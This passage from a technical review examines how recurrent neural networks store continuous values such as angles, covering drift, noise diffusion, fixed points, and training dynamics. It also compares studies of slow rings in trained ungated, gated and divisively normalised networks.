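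Mo proves bounds of this kind for any number of dimensions, if the errors are small enough compared with 1 − ρ. He tested the scaling in two families of six networks, one family trained, with seven error sizes from 0.00001 to 0.01. On a plot of the logarithm of the change in rate against the logarithm of the error, a first-order effect has a slope of 1 and a second-order effect a slope of 2. The slopes for leakage were 2.004 and 2.023. The slope for direct damage was 1.0006, but this is weak evidence because, as Mo points out, the way he inserted the damage largely determines the slope. A less controlled test on eight further networks, with input moving the state, gave noisier slopes of 0.92 ± 0.10 and 2.04 ± 0.09.

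To test how often errors cause direct damage rather than leakage, Mo also added random matrices to the update near a stored state, without choosing how much of each they would cause. When most entries of the matrix were nonzero, direct damage outweighed leakage in 97% of cases, and the effect was first-order. When only about 10% of the entries were nonzero, direct damage outweighed leakage in 41% of cases, and the average slope was 1.9, with a large spread between networks. These matrices were artificial, and Mo does not claim that they resemble the errors of real hardware or training. Still, the results suggest that unstructured errors usually cause some direct damage, which dominates once the errors are small. A network gets the full benefit of the second-order effect only if its structure excludes direct damage.

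These rates also predicted how quickly nearby values merge. In networks that stored two angles, Mo damaged the update, started 16 states at a distance of 0.08 from a fixed point, and recorded how long each took to come within 0.04 of it. In the 41 cases where all 16 states did so, the median ratio between predicted and measured times was within about 1% of 1.

### What a zero Lyapunov exponent leaves open

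The *Lyapunov exponent* of a direction is the long-run exponential rate at which two nearby states separate or approach each other along it. An exact continuum has an exponent of zero along itself. A zero exponent does not guarantee perfect memory, however, because a ring with steady drift also has an exponent of zero.

Suppose the angle obeys dθ/dt = εω(θ), and ω is never zero. Two nearby states then follow the same path, one a fixed time behind the other. The distance between them is the time lag multiplied by the current speed, so it changes only as the speed does. If the speed varies between 0.0005 and 0.0015 radians per step, the distance can grow or shrink by at most a factor of 3, however many times the states go round. The exponent is therefore zero, even though the error in the stored angle grows to 180 degrees. Mo concludes that a nonzero exponent can be used to detect contraction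 as values settle at a stable point, but not systematic drift.

Ranking memories by how close their exponent is to zero can even put them in the wrong order. At the stable points of the n-well rings, the exponent is −nε, or −0.004 per step for n = 4 and −0.016 for n = 16. The ring with 16 stable points contracts four times as fast as the ring with 4, but its long-run mean error is a quarter as large. Steady drift has an exponent of zero, the same as a perfect memory, but its error averages 90 degrees over a full turn if the decoder doesn't correct for the drift.

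### Noise on an exact continuum

So far the state has moved without noise. Now take a ring of fixed points with no drift, and let noise shift the stored angle at every step by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nothing on the ring reverses a shift, so after t steps the error is the sum of t independent shifts. The variances of independent quantities add, which gives:

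variance = σ²t

If noise adds an independent random shift with standard deviation σ at each step, the variance of the error along the ring is σ²t after t steps, and the typical error is σ√t. Across the ring, each step multiplies the old displacement by ρ before the noise adds a new one, so the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3σ² for ρ = 0.9. Errors along the ring accumulate because a network that adds up small inputs also adds up small random shifts, and it can't correct them without also pulling correctly stored values towards particular points on the ring.

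With noise of σ = 0.01 radians per step, the typical error reaches 5 degrees after 76 steps and 9 degrees after 256. Halving the noise quadruples the time it takes to produce a given error, whereas halving the speed of a steady drift only doubles it. If the ring also drifts steadily by 0.001 radians per step, noise causes the larger error for the first 100 steps, and drift does after that.

Researchers have analyzed this random wandering in most detail for activity bumps in ring models. Most analyses treat it as approximately Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent shifts. *Distinct excitatory and inhibitory bump wandering in a stochastic neural field* (2022) relaxes this assumption for a model in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons have separate bumps, because the bumps' interactions affect how they wander.

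#### How the ring's size changes the diffusion

Noise usually acts on the activities of the units, and the same noise can shift the stored value by different amounts. On a circle of radius r, a small displacement along the circle changes the angle by the displacement divided by r. If the noise adds a variance of q per unit time in every direction of state space, the variance of the angle therefore grows at the rate

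q/r²

so a circle twice as large has a quarter of the diffusion. Mo's general formula is ZQZᵀ, where Q is the covariance that the noise adds to the state per unit time, and Z contains the derivatives of the decoded values with respect to the state. He proves that when the noise is equal in all directions, no accurate decoder can do better than one that ignores displacements across the continuum. A decoder that responds to them adds to the wandering.

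The dynamics can also turn noise across the continuum into errors along it. In the two-variable model, one-way leakage from z to y doesn't affect the rate of forgetting, but it makes a single random displacement z add bz to the stored value in the first step, ρbz in the second, and so on, for a total of bz/(1 − ρ). With b = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, a tenth of every displacement is eventually added to the stored value.

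Larger networks have less diffusion if their units have independent noise. When every unit contributes equally to the ring, r² is proportional to the number of units, so doubling the number halves the rate at which the variance grows. Burak and Fiete derived a more fundamental limit for networks of randomly spiking neurons in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons* (2012). Even in a perfectly tuned attractor, diffusion can't fall below a minimum, which is higher when an ideal observer could read the stored value less accurately from the network's activity at one moment.

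#### Mo's experiment with twenty seeds

Mo tested the effect of geometry in networks that store two angles on two circles. The symmetry of the equations rules out any drift that varies with the angles, and the squared radii of the circles always sum to 2. One circle started with eight times the radius of the other, so by the q/r² rule the angle on the smaller circle has 64 times the diffusion of the angle on the larger one. Mo trained five versions of the network from each of twenty random seeds. Two versions had fixed radii, unequal in one and equal in the other. The other three could adjust their radii during training. One of these used the ordinary loss alone, one added noise to the state, and one added a penalty on the predicted diffusion.

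The test lasted 256 steps, four times as long as the training sequences. The table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) error of the worse of the two angles, averaged over seeds.

| Version | Final ratio of radii | Error with noise | Error without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed unequal circles | 8.0 | 0.845 rad | 0.103 rad |
| Adjustable, ordinary training | 8.1 | 0.852 rad | 0.103 rad |
| Adjustable, noise in training | 1.8 | 0.232 rad | 0.121 rad |
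| Adjustable, diffusion penalty | 1.8 | 0.229 rad | 0.103 rad |
| Fixed equal circles | 1.0 | 0.179 rad | 0.103 rad |

Ordinary training did not correct the bad geometry, because the radii do not affect the error when there is no noise. The penalty reduced the error under noise for all twenty seeds, by 0.623 radians (36 degrees) on average, and did not measurably raise the noise-free error. Training with noise worked about as well but raised the noise-free error by 0.018 radians.

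The q/r² rule accounts for most of these numbers. The noise in the experiment had q = 0.0009, and 256 steps correspond to 25.6 units of time. For equal circles of radius 1, the rule predicts a diffusion error of 0.152 radians. Combining this with the noise-free error gives 0.183 radians, close to the measured 0.179. For the small circle in the unequal networks, the same calculation gives 0.87 radians, compared with a measured 0.85.

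The size of the improvement is weak evidence about ordinary networks, because Mo chose an unfavourable starting point and let training adjust only the two radii. Equal circles are also not always best. If the noise on circle i is vᵢ times some common level, the total diffusion is smallest when each squared radius is proportional to √vᵢ, so noisier circles should be larger. Mo confirmed this in networks with four and eight angles, using sixteen seeds for each. A penalty designed for unequal noise did better than one designed for equal noise when the noise was unequal, and worse when it was equal.

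### Using wells to resist noise

A larger ring slows diffusion but doesn't stop it. Stable points can almost stop it, because each one pulls the state back after a small random shift. In the trough picture, each stable point is the bottom of a shallow well in the floor, and the stored value can't move far unless noise pushes the state over a ridge into another well. The wells also bias the memory, because they pull correctly stored values towards their bottoms too.

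*Wandering bumps in stochastic neural fields* (Kilpatrick and Ermentrout, 2012) analyses this effect for bumps of activity in a continuous sheet of neurons. It finds that uneven inputs or connections can temporarily pin a bump at a finite number of locations. As the ripples in the connections become narrower and more numerous, the bump's effective diffusion approaches that in a perfectly even network.

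The n-well ring shows why. Add noise with a variance of v per step to dθ/dt = −ε sin nθ. A standard formula for diffusion over a periodic landscape gives the long-run rate at which the variance grows:

v_eff = v / I₀(2ε/(nv))²

I₀ is a modified Bessel function, which equals 1 at zero and grows almost exponentially for large arguments. The height of the ridges between wells is proportional to ε/n, so with a fixed maximum drift speed, adding wells makes each one shallower. For ε = 0.001 and v = 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per step), 4 wells reduce the diffusion by a factor of about 740, 16 wells by a factor of 2, and 64 wells by only 5%.

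This reverses the ranking of the noise-free rings. After 10,000 steps, the RMS error is about 57 degrees on a level ring, about 40 degrees with 16 wells and roughly 28 degrees with 4. With 4 wells the rounding error is large, but the state then rarely changes wells. With 16 wells the rounding is finer, but noise moves the state to a neighbouring well every few thousand steps, and the 4 bits are gradually lost. A level ring is better for short delays, because its error takes about 2,400 steps to reach 28 degrees. The best number of wells therefore depends on how long the memory must last and how noisy the network is.

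Making the 16 wells steeper would give both fine rounding and strong protection. With ε = 0.004, they would be as deep as the original 4 and reduce diffusion by the same factor of 740, but the rounding error would be only a quarter as large. This suits a network that only has to hold a value, but it makes integration harder. Without noise, a constant input of u radians per step moves the state from one well to the next only if u exceeds ε, so raising ε from 0.001 to 0.004 quadruples the input needed to move the state. The bistable integrator of Koulakov and colleagues has a similar dead zone for weak commands.

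## Why training stops short of an exact attractor

A designer can choose how many wells a memory has and how steep they are, but training produces whatever flow lowers the network's *loss*, a measure of its errors on the training examples. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Even when an exact continuum would give the lowest possible loss, gradient descent usually ends near one without reaching it. How close it gets depends largely on how long the training task requires the network to remember.

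### A memory with one weight

The simplest network that can learn to remember has one unit and one weight:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁

Suppose it starts at h₀ = 1 and should still be at 1 after T steps. Its value is then a^T, so the squared error and its gradient are:

L = (1 − a^T)²

dL/da = −2T·a^(T−1)·(1 − a^T)

The loss is lowest at a = 1, where the memory is exact. But the last factor of the gradient goes to zero as a approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks as the memory improves. The table shows this for T = 256.

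| Error after 256 steps | 1 − a | Loss | Size of gradient | Time constant | Lost after 2,560 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00087 | 0.04 | 82 | 1,150 steps | 89% |
| 5% | 0.00020 | 0.0025 | 24 | 5,000 steps | 40% |
| 1% | 0.000039 | 0.0001 | 5 | 25,500 steps | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.0000039 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 256,000 steps | 1% |

A network that stops training at an error of 5% therefore loses 40% of its stored value after ten times the training delay. For small errors, the loss is about (T/τ)², where τ is the memory's time constant. Making the memory ten times longer at the same T requires a loss a hundred times lower. Training to the same loss with T = 2,560 also makes the memory ten times longer. For a given loss, the time scale of the drift is therefore proportional to the *training horizon*, the longest time over which the loss requires the network to remember. At an error of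 5%, τ is about 20 times the horizon.

Long enough training can bring the weight arbitrarily close to 1 even though the gradient vanishes there, provided the learning rate η (the factor that turns a gradient into a change of weight) is small enough. Near a = 1 the gradient is about −2T²(1 − a), so each update multiplies the gap 1 − a by the same factor, 1 − 2ηT². In a realistic network, other effects on the weights stop the gap from shrinking further.

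### Noise, rare values and the end of the trial

Training usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so every update contains some error. Suppose that η is 10⁻⁶ in the one-weight network and that each update also changes the weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The weight then wanders around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, and half the time it is above 1, where the stored value grows. When the randomness comes from the gradient, a learning rate four times lower roughly halves the wandering, but it also slows the training. (The one-weight task is a special case, because a = 1 is best for every example and random batches would add no noise there. In a larger network, the best weights typically differ between examples.)

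Noise in the state changes the best weight itself. If each step adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to h, the average loss near a = 1 is approximately:

T²(1 − a)² + σ²T − σ²T²(1 − a)

The error is lowest at 1 − a = σ²/2. A slight leak loses some of the stored value but also removes some of the accumulated noise, and for very small leaks the second effect is larger. With σ = 0.01, the best time constant is 20,000 steps, so an exact attractor is not optimal for this task.

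The same noise also pushes the state off the continuum. The variance in that direction levels off at 50σ² if displacements shrink by 1% per step, but at only 1.3σ² if they halve. If these displacements affect the output, a faster return lowers the loss, so training with state noise strengthens the attraction towards the manifold. Without noise, displaced states may never occur during training, and the loss then does not depend on whether they return. State noise can therefore help produce the gap between fast and slow rates, as Ságodi and colleagues argue for their trained networks, even though it favours a small leak along the continuum.

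The loss also averages over stored values, so the state can drift quickly where examples are rare. An error of 50% on 1% of the examples adds as much to a squared loss as an error of 5% on all of them. If a ring network trains on only eight equally spaced angles, the drift dθ/dt = −ε sin 8θ gives zero loss for any positive ε, because it is zero at all eight. Every other angle still drifts to the nearest trained one, except the eight saddles midway between trained angles.

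The loss also doesn't depend on anything that happens after the last time step, so with a short delay it is almost the same for the rings with 1, 4 and 16 stable points. A fixed delay even allows steady drift. If the state drifts around the ring by 0.001 radians per step and every trial lasts 256 steps, a readout that subtracts 0.256 radians is correct at the end of the trial but wrong at any other time. Varying the delay between trials rules out this solution, but the loss still doesn't depend on what happens after the longest delay used.

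### How a linear network learns to integrate

The one-weight network has a memory direction from the start, but a larger network has to form one. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) calculates how this happens in a linear network whose input is white noise, a random signal with independent values at different moments. The target output is a leaky running total of the input, in which each contribution decays as e^(−c*t). Gradient descent adjusts the recurrent weights, the *read-in* weights that carry the input to the units, and the readout weights, all of which start as small random numbers.

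Learning then has two phases. First, growth of the read-in weights along any direction drives growth of the readout weights along it, and vice versa, so the two converge on the average of their starting directions. The recurrent weights grow stronger along the same direction, which moves one of their eigenvalues away from the cluster formed by the others. In the second phase this eigenvalue, 1 − c, approaches its target, 1 − c*, while the network's response to a brief input takes the form u²e^(−ct). Here u is the common size of the read-in and readout weights along the shared direction. Only two numbers are left to learn, and they change with training time s as follows:

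dc/ds = u²·[u²/(2c²) − 2/(c + c*)²]

du/ds = −u·[u²/c − 2/(c + c*)]

The stable end point is u = 1 and c = c*. A simulated network of 250 units followed these equations closely.

Bordelon and colleagues studied very long memories by holding u at 1 and letting c* approach zero. The first equation becomes dc/ds = −3/(2c²), so learning accelerates as the memory gets longer. If c starts at 1, it takes seven eighths of the total training time to reach 0.5, which only doubles the time constant. In the last eighth, the time constant goes from 2 to infinity. The loss curve therefore shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

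This is the opposite of the one-weight network, where learning slows down near the exact memory. The two differ because the loss here covers all times after each input, so the penalty for a leak keeps increasing as the memory lengthens, whereas a horizon of T steps limits that penalty. But the exact result assumes infinitely small updates. With u fixed, gradient descent in finite steps is stable near the target only if the learning rate is below 4c*³. Making the target memory ten times longer lowers this limit by a factor of a thousand, and at c* = 0 no positive rate is stable.

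Bordelon and colleagues call the final network a "detuned line attractor". But the target was leaky, so this result isn't evidence that training falls short of an exact line attractor when the task requires one.

A network can also learn to integrate without a single slow direction. If the initial weights are larger, a big network can match the target by combining decay rates it already has, while its recurrent weights change almost not at all. This works when c* lies between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, where σ is now the spread of the initial weights. For a time constant of 100, σ must exceed 0.99, and at σ = 1 the initial network is on the edge of instability. Bordelon and colleagues also constructed chains of units, each feeding only the next, whose loss falls exponentially with the length of the chain. A network can therefore have low error on an integration task without even an approximate line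 attractor.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, added noise inside the network. During the alignment phase, this noise slows weight growth along the noisier directions. For a target with a long memory and a unit leak rate, weights along a nearly noise-free direction grow at a rate of about 1, compared with 0.78 along a direction with a noise variance of 1. After five units of training time, weights along the quieter direction have grown 3 times as much. The memory direction therefore depends less on the random starting weights.

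If the read-in and readout are fixed at 1, noise also shortens the learned memory, as it did with one weight. The best decay rate becomes

c = c*·√(1 + σ²)/(2 − √(1 + σ²))

where σ² is the noise variance along the memory direction. At σ² = 0.21, the best memory is 18% shorter than the target, and from σ² = 3 upwards the loss is lowest for a network that forgets instantly. When the read-in and readout can change size without any penalty, training avoids this loss of memory. The read-in grows and the readout shrinks, which makes the signal large compared with the noise, much as a larger ring slows diffusion.

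### Ghost points and sudden learning

Training recurrent networks on memory tasks often produces a long plateau and then a sudden improvement in nonlinear networks too. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain one form of it with the ghost that two merged fixed points leave behind. Their model is the standard equation for a ghost, with a state κ and a trainable parameter r:

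dκ/dt = r + κ²

The state starts at κ = 0, and for positive r it escapes to infinity after π/(2√r) time units. The task is to give an output of 0 until time T and an output of 1 from T to 2T. If the output switches at the moment of escape, the best value is

r* = π²/(4T²)

so the horizon again determines the speed, because r is the speed at the ghost. In this task it is also possible to be too slow. If r is below r*/4, the state does not escape before the trial ends, and a slightly larger r gives exactly the same wrong output. The gradient is therefore zero, and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region the *no-learning zone*. It includes every r at or below zero, where the model has a true fixed point.

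The loss is nearly flat when r is large and steep near r*. At 10r* its slope is about 32 times smaller than at r*, which explains the plateau. In a simulation with T = 100 that started at 10r*, the loss fell abruptly after about 1,500 updates. No bifurcation occurred, since r stayed positive throughout. It then oscillated, because the slope changes sign abruptly at r* instead of fading to zero. An update that is too large can throw r from there into the no-learning zone, which sets a critical learning rate of:

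3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100 this is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller.

Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of 100 units whose recurrent weights derive from a single pair of vectors. At a low learning rate, the loss dropped as a ghost formed, and the network had one fixed point before and after. At a higher rate, new fixed points appeared and the gradient almost vanished. Networks with unrestricted weights tolerated higher learning rates. Making the output switch less sharply let networks leave the no-learning zone.

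A single ghost can delay a response, but it does not hold a graded value. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, by Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), examines a task that requires holding one, in which networks add two numbers shown at different times in a trial. One piecewise-linear network of 40 units made little progress for 120 passes through the training data. Its slow points then rearranged within a few passes, its accuracy jumped, and further training only refined the new arrangement.

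Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained 100 networks with weights built from a single pair of vectors, because one equation then describes the memory and its velocity can be plotted directly. These networks solved the task with approximate line attractors that covered the full range of required outputs, from 0 to 2. The velocity along these lines was small but not zero, and the lines did not necessarily arise through a bifurcation. A network can therefore acquire a usable graded memory by slowing its flow, without first creating a continuum of fixed points.

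### Memory and the learning signal

The vanishing training signals that led to the LSTM are also relevant to whether learning needs a continuous attractor. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, point out that the only part of the gradient that spans the whole delay is the derivative of the late state with respect to the early one. The learning signal therefore vanishes or explodes whenever a small change in the early state does.

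In the one-weight network, the gradient can be small either because the error signal has decayed or because the task is solved. At a = 0.9 and T = 256, the error is almost 100%, but the gradient is only about 10⁻⁹ because the factor a^(T−1) is nearly zero. At a = 1 that factor is 1, so an error would produce a large gradient. The gradient is zero only because there is no error.

A network with two stable points can remember one bit forever, but its gradients, which carry the learning signal, vanish over long delays because small displacements within each basin die out. A lasting signal requires a direction with a Lyapunov exponent of zero, along which displacements neither grow nor shrink exponentially. A continuous attractor has such directions, but the weight changes made during learning can destroy it. Park and colleagues give the example of a network with dx/dt = tanh(Wx) and all weights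 at zero. Every state is a fixed point, so signals persist unchanged until gradient descent changes the weights. The original LSTM avoided this problem because it had no forget gate, and no trainable parameter could make its cells leak.

A stable limit cycle also has a zero Lyapunov exponent, and it survives small changes to the weights. Park and colleagues therefore propose starting training from a collection of independent oscillators, one for each pair of units, which gives up to n/2 zero exponents in a network of n units. They conjecture that such oscillators are the only structurally stable dynamics that generally carry learning signals over unlimited times. The argument for a single cycle does not fully support this conjecture, because weak coupling can lock several oscillators together, and Park and colleagues note that full locking leaves only one zero exponent.

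They tested the idea by initializing standard networks and gated recurrent units to oscillate, then letting training change all the recurrent weights. On two of four benchmarks (a copying task and the classification of images presented as sequences), only networks initialized this way learned reliably. On the other two, they learned faster and reached better solutions. After training, many of the networks no longer oscillated, so the dynamics that carry the learning signal can differ from those that solve the task.

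If the phase of an oscillator stores the memory, periods must again be fine-tuned, because reading the phase requires a second oscillator with exactly the same period. Park and colleagues suggest that fixed biological delays could keep the periods equal.

They conclude that continuous working memory does not require a continuous attractor. Training over a finite horizon of T steps does not require one either. Along a direction with time constant τ, a fraction e^(−T/τ) of the learning signal remains after T steps, which is 37% if τ equals the horizon and 0.005% if τ is a tenth of it. A direction only has to be slow for learning to begin, and further training can then make it slower.

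## What dynamics trained networks turn out to have

A network can pass a memory task with a slow ring, an oscillation, or a chain of units that has no slow direction. Several groups have trained networks on memory tasks and mapped the flow inside them to find out which of these training produces. Most of the networks that stored an angle had a slow ring with a few isolated fixed points on it. The studies differ on how flat these rings are and whether gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs form them reliably.

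### Locating the ring

Ságodi and colleagues used two tasks that require remembering an angle. In the integration task, the network receives a starting angle and then an angular velocity at each of 256 steps, and must output the sine and cosine of the current angle throughout. In the memory-guided saccade task (a saccade is a rapid eye movement), the network receives the position of a target on a circle and must output it when cued, after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. Each saccade trial lasts 512 steps.

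They trained ungated networks with three response functions (ReLU, tanh, and tanh with its negative values cut off), as well as LSTMs and GRUs. They trained ten networks of each kind at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units), but gave the LSTMs half as many units to keep the number of parameters similar. Training took 5,000 updates, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the state at every step.

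Their search for the slow manifold had five steps.

1. Run 1,024 trajectories without noise, starting with inputs from the task, and let the network evolve for 16 times the length of a trial.
2. Keep the states whose speed is below a thousandth of the highest speed on the same trajectory.
3. Among these, select the states whose outputs lie closest to the target circle, and fit a smooth closed curve through them.
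4. Measure the direction of the drift at 1,024 points on the curve. Wherever the direction reverses, there is a fixed point, which is stable if the flow on both sides points towards it and a saddle if it points away.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian along the curve, to check that the state returns to the curve much faster than it moves along it.

The third step always produces a closed curve, even if the slow states don't form one, so other evidence is needed to show that the ring is real. As a useful independent check, long simulated trajectories did end at the stable points found in step 4. Near some saddles, however, the measured flow seemed to point off the curve. Ságodi and colleagues attribute this to numerical inaccuracy. That is plausible, because if the curve is slightly misplaced, the flow measured on it includes a velocity back towards the true ring, which can exceed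 the slow drift.

### Fixed points on the ring and errors in the memory

The most common result was a ring with alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of fixed points varied widely between networks. A less common solution to the saccade task was a slow torus, where the state keeps circling a small loop whose position on a larger ring stores the angle.

Ságodi and colleagues show the eigenvalues for two example networks, one for each task. In both, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero along the ring, and the second largest was clearly separated from it. One would expect this fluctuation from a ring with isolated fixed points, because nearby states converge around a stable point and separate around a saddle.

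The memory errors of the networks trained on integration stayed within the drift-speed bound at 256 steps. Since no motion along a ring can exceed this bound, this mainly shows that the measured speeds are accurate. In the more informative long-run results, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as it is on a ring with evenly spaced points.

These results cover only networks that learned the task well. Ságodi and colleagues left out every network with a normalised squared error above −20 decibels, or 1% of the squared size of the target. For a target on a circle of radius 1, this is a typical error of 0.1, or about 6 degrees. (Their printed formula divides by the average of the target instead of its average square, which must be a misprint, because the average is about zero for angles spread evenly around a circle.) The cut-off is reasonable, since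 the method cannot meaningfully analyse a network that never learned to store an angle. At one point they write that all the solutions contain a slow manifold of the right shape, but in their section on limitations they write "most solutions", based on a representative set.

The method also worked in two dimensions. Networks trained to integrate two angles at once had a slow torus with isolated fixed points on it, and those with more fixed points again had better long-term memory.

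Networks don't seem to need training on every angle to form approximate continuous attractors. Ságodi and colleagues mention earlier reports that these attractors also emerge in networks trained only at sampled points. The smoothness of the network's responses presumably produces the ring between the samples.

### Networks with divisive normalisation

Gu, Su and colleagues asked whether a different architecture would produce a flatter ring. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, they built networks in which a second population of units, G, divides the input to the main population, R:

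τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I)/(η + G)

τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R)

Here I is the external input, f is the response function, and the division acts on each unit separately. The constants η prevent division by zero. All the weights in J and W are positive, so more activity in R increases the divisor.

A simplified case shows how this can help with fine-tuning. Suppose that all units share one divisor and that f(R) = R. Without input, the network is at rest when

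JR = (η + G)R

so R is an eigenvector of J, and the divisor equals its eigenvalue. If every weight in J grows by 1%, the activity rises until the divisor has also grown by 1%, and the effective feedback gain is exactly 1 again. Normalisation therefore corrects the shared errors that do the most harm in an ordinary integrator.

Normalisation does not entirely remove the need for tuning. A network can store a graded value as the balance between two patterns of activity only if the patterns have equal eigenvalues. Otherwise the pattern with the lower eigenvalue fades. The shared divisor sets the overall gain, but something else has to make the eigenvalues equal so that the network can hold every position on the ring.

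#### Flat rings on the saccade task

Gu and colleagues used the same two tasks and three sizes, with five networks per configuration. On the saccade task, most fixed points in their normalised networks were what they call marginal, and the maximum drift speed was between about 0.0001 and 0.001 per step. Over the longest delay of 400 steps, drift at these speeds would produce errors of at most 2.3 and 23 degrees respectively.

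A "marginal" point, however, is any fixed point whose largest eigenvalue has a magnitude within 0.001 of 1. This includes every stable point with a time constant above about 1,000 steps, twice the length of a trial. If the drift varies sinusoidally around the ring and never exceeds 0.0001 radians per step, even a ring with only eight evenly spaced stable points would have all eight counted as marginal. Gu and colleagues also found their candidates by looking for places where the drift changes direction, which on an exact continuum would happen only through rounding errors. The results therefore show that drift around the ring is very slow, but the number of marginal points is little help in determining whether the ring is a continuum.

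The ring they measured is also different from the one that holds the memory during the delay. In their version of the task, the network must output zero until the cue. They start from states at the end of a trial, when the network is reporting the angle, and measure the drift in its output. This ring must also hold the angle, for between 92 and 442 steps, but the loss penalises errors at every step, whereas a slow drift during the silent delay would not show up in the output until the cue.

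#### More complicated dynamics on the integration task

On the integration task, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly had alternating stable points and saddles. The normalised networks had more saddles than stable points, along with some marginal points and limit cycles. Gu and colleagues interpret the saddles as slow channels that let the input move the state smoothly around the ring.

Stable points and saddles come in equal numbers on an attracting ring, so the unequal numbers here need some explanation. Some stable points may have been slow enough to count as marginal. Another possibility is that some saddles attract states along the ring but repel them in another direction. The classification doesn't distinguish these from ordinary saddles, and a ring that contains them is not attracting everywhere.

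The eigenvalues also leave some doubt about the attraction. On the saccade task they formed two clear groups, near 0 and near 1, but on the integration task some fell between these groups, and some complex pairs had magnitudes close to 1. Gu and colleagues argue that these pairs provide the rotation needed for integration. But they computed the eigenvalues with the input switched off, when the stored angle should stay still. Under that condition, such a pair describes a slowly decaying oscillation around the stored state. This second slow process makes the separation between fast and slow directions less clear.

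#### Is the division necessary?

To isolate the effect of division, Gu and colleagues replaced it with subtraction. The subtractive networks were about as accurate on both tasks, and on the saccade task their fixed points and eigenvalues were nearly identical to those of the normalised networks. Their dynamics differed only on integration, where the subtractive networks had many more stable points. Division therefore seems to make the ring flatter when the input keeps changing, but it isn't necessary for good performance or for a slow ring.

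A flatter ring can also perform worse over long periods. When Gu and colleagues extended the integration test to 2,048 steps, eight times the training length, the error of the normalised networks kept growing, while the errors of the subtractive and gated networks levelled off because their stable points corrected small random shifts. On the saccade task, the normalised and subtractive networks both had flat rings, and their errors grew almost identically.

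The normalised networks also had simpler weights. Gu and colleagues measured this by the effective rank, the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values. With 256 units, it was 35 to 38 for the normalised networks, 51 to 52 for the subtractive ones and at least 240 for the gated ones on the integration task. The low rank probably does not create the ring, because Gu and colleagues found similar slow manifolds in ORGaNICs, an existing circuit model that also uses divisive normalisation, even though its effective rank grew in proportion to its size.

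### Can gated networks learn a slow ring?

Gu and colleagues report that GRUs and LSTMs completely failed to learn the saccade task at every learning rate they tried. But Ságodi and colleagues say in an appendix that their trained LSTMs and GRUs had the same kind of slow ring as their other networks.

These reports may not conflict. The appendix gives errors at the length of a trial but doesn't name the task. If the task was integration, gated networks learned it in both studies, and both groups found stable points alternating with saddles. The two groups would then differ only in how they describe the result. Gu and colleagues call it a shattered manifold, while Ságodi and colleagues count such a ring as an approximate continuous attractor.

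Gu and colleagues found reliable rings in about 90% of their normalised networks but in fewer than half of their gated ones. They counted a ring as reliable if there were enough slow states and these covered at least a quarter of the circle. This test sets a low bar for shape, but it also depends on speed, because faster parts of a ring don't count as covered. A gated network could therefore have a complete ring and still fail if its state moved too quickly along much of it.

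The two groups also selected networks differently. With 128 units, the normalised networks scored −15.6 decibels on integration, a typical error of about 9.5 degrees. They would have missed the −20 decibel cut-off that Ságodi and colleagues used. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because Gu and colleagues tested with noise and used a velocity signal made of three sine waves plus a constant, whereas Ságodi and colleagues used a smooth random one.

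#### What a GRU can represent

Gu and colleagues explain the failure on the saccade task by a structural bias of gated networks towards isolated attractors, citing an analysis of GRUs in continuous time. That analysis, *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019), starts from the GRU's update without input:

hₜ = z ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) ⊙ tanh(U(r ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

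The update gate z sets how much of the old state each unit keeps, and the reset gate r sets how much of it enters the new candidate value. Both gates depend on the state and lie strictly between 0 and 1. Subtracting hₜ₋₁ from both sides gives the change in one step, which is also one step in the numerical solution of:

dh/dt = (1 − z) ⊙ [−h + tanh(U(r ⊙ h) + b)]

Like the smooth gates in Can and Krishnamurthy's model, the update gate can slow the state down but can't create fixed points, so the state stops changing only where the bracketed term is zero.

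A GRU with one unit therefore has only isolated fixed points, whatever its weights, so it can't have a line attractor. The bracket is an analytic function of h (it equals its Taylor series near every point), so if it were zero on an interval, it would be zero everywhere. But it can't be zero at h = 2, because the tanh is always between −1 and 1. This argument does not rule out a closed curve of fixed points in a larger network.

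A GRU can still have a slow manifold, because z can be very close to 1. The ungated networks of Ságodi and colleagues also ended up with isolated fixed points, but they learned the saccade task. So a tendency towards isolated attractors is not enough to explain why the GRUs and LSTMs failed.

#### A possible explanation in the starting weights

The starting weights may explain it better. In the saccade task, the learning signal has to travel back from the report to the target, across a delay of at least 50 steps. Gu and colleagues set the bias of the GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate to 1 at the start of training. At that setting, with no other input to the gate, a unit keeps about 73% of its value at each step, so direct copying preserves less than a millionth of the signal over 50 steps.

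The normalised networks started with units that kept about 90% of their value per step, or about 0.5% over the same delay. The ungated networks of Ságodi and colleagues also started at 90% if they used the time step of 0.1 given in their training section, but another part of the supplement uses a time step of 1. Feedback between units raises all these figures, so they are only a rough guide. Still, both architectures known to have learned the saccade task probably started with much slower units than the gated networks that failed.

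In an LSTM or GRU, a gate bias of about 6 would give a time constant of 400 steps, the longest delay in the task. Training gated networks with that bias would be a simple test of this explanation. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the gated networks might learn the task with "task-specific tricks".

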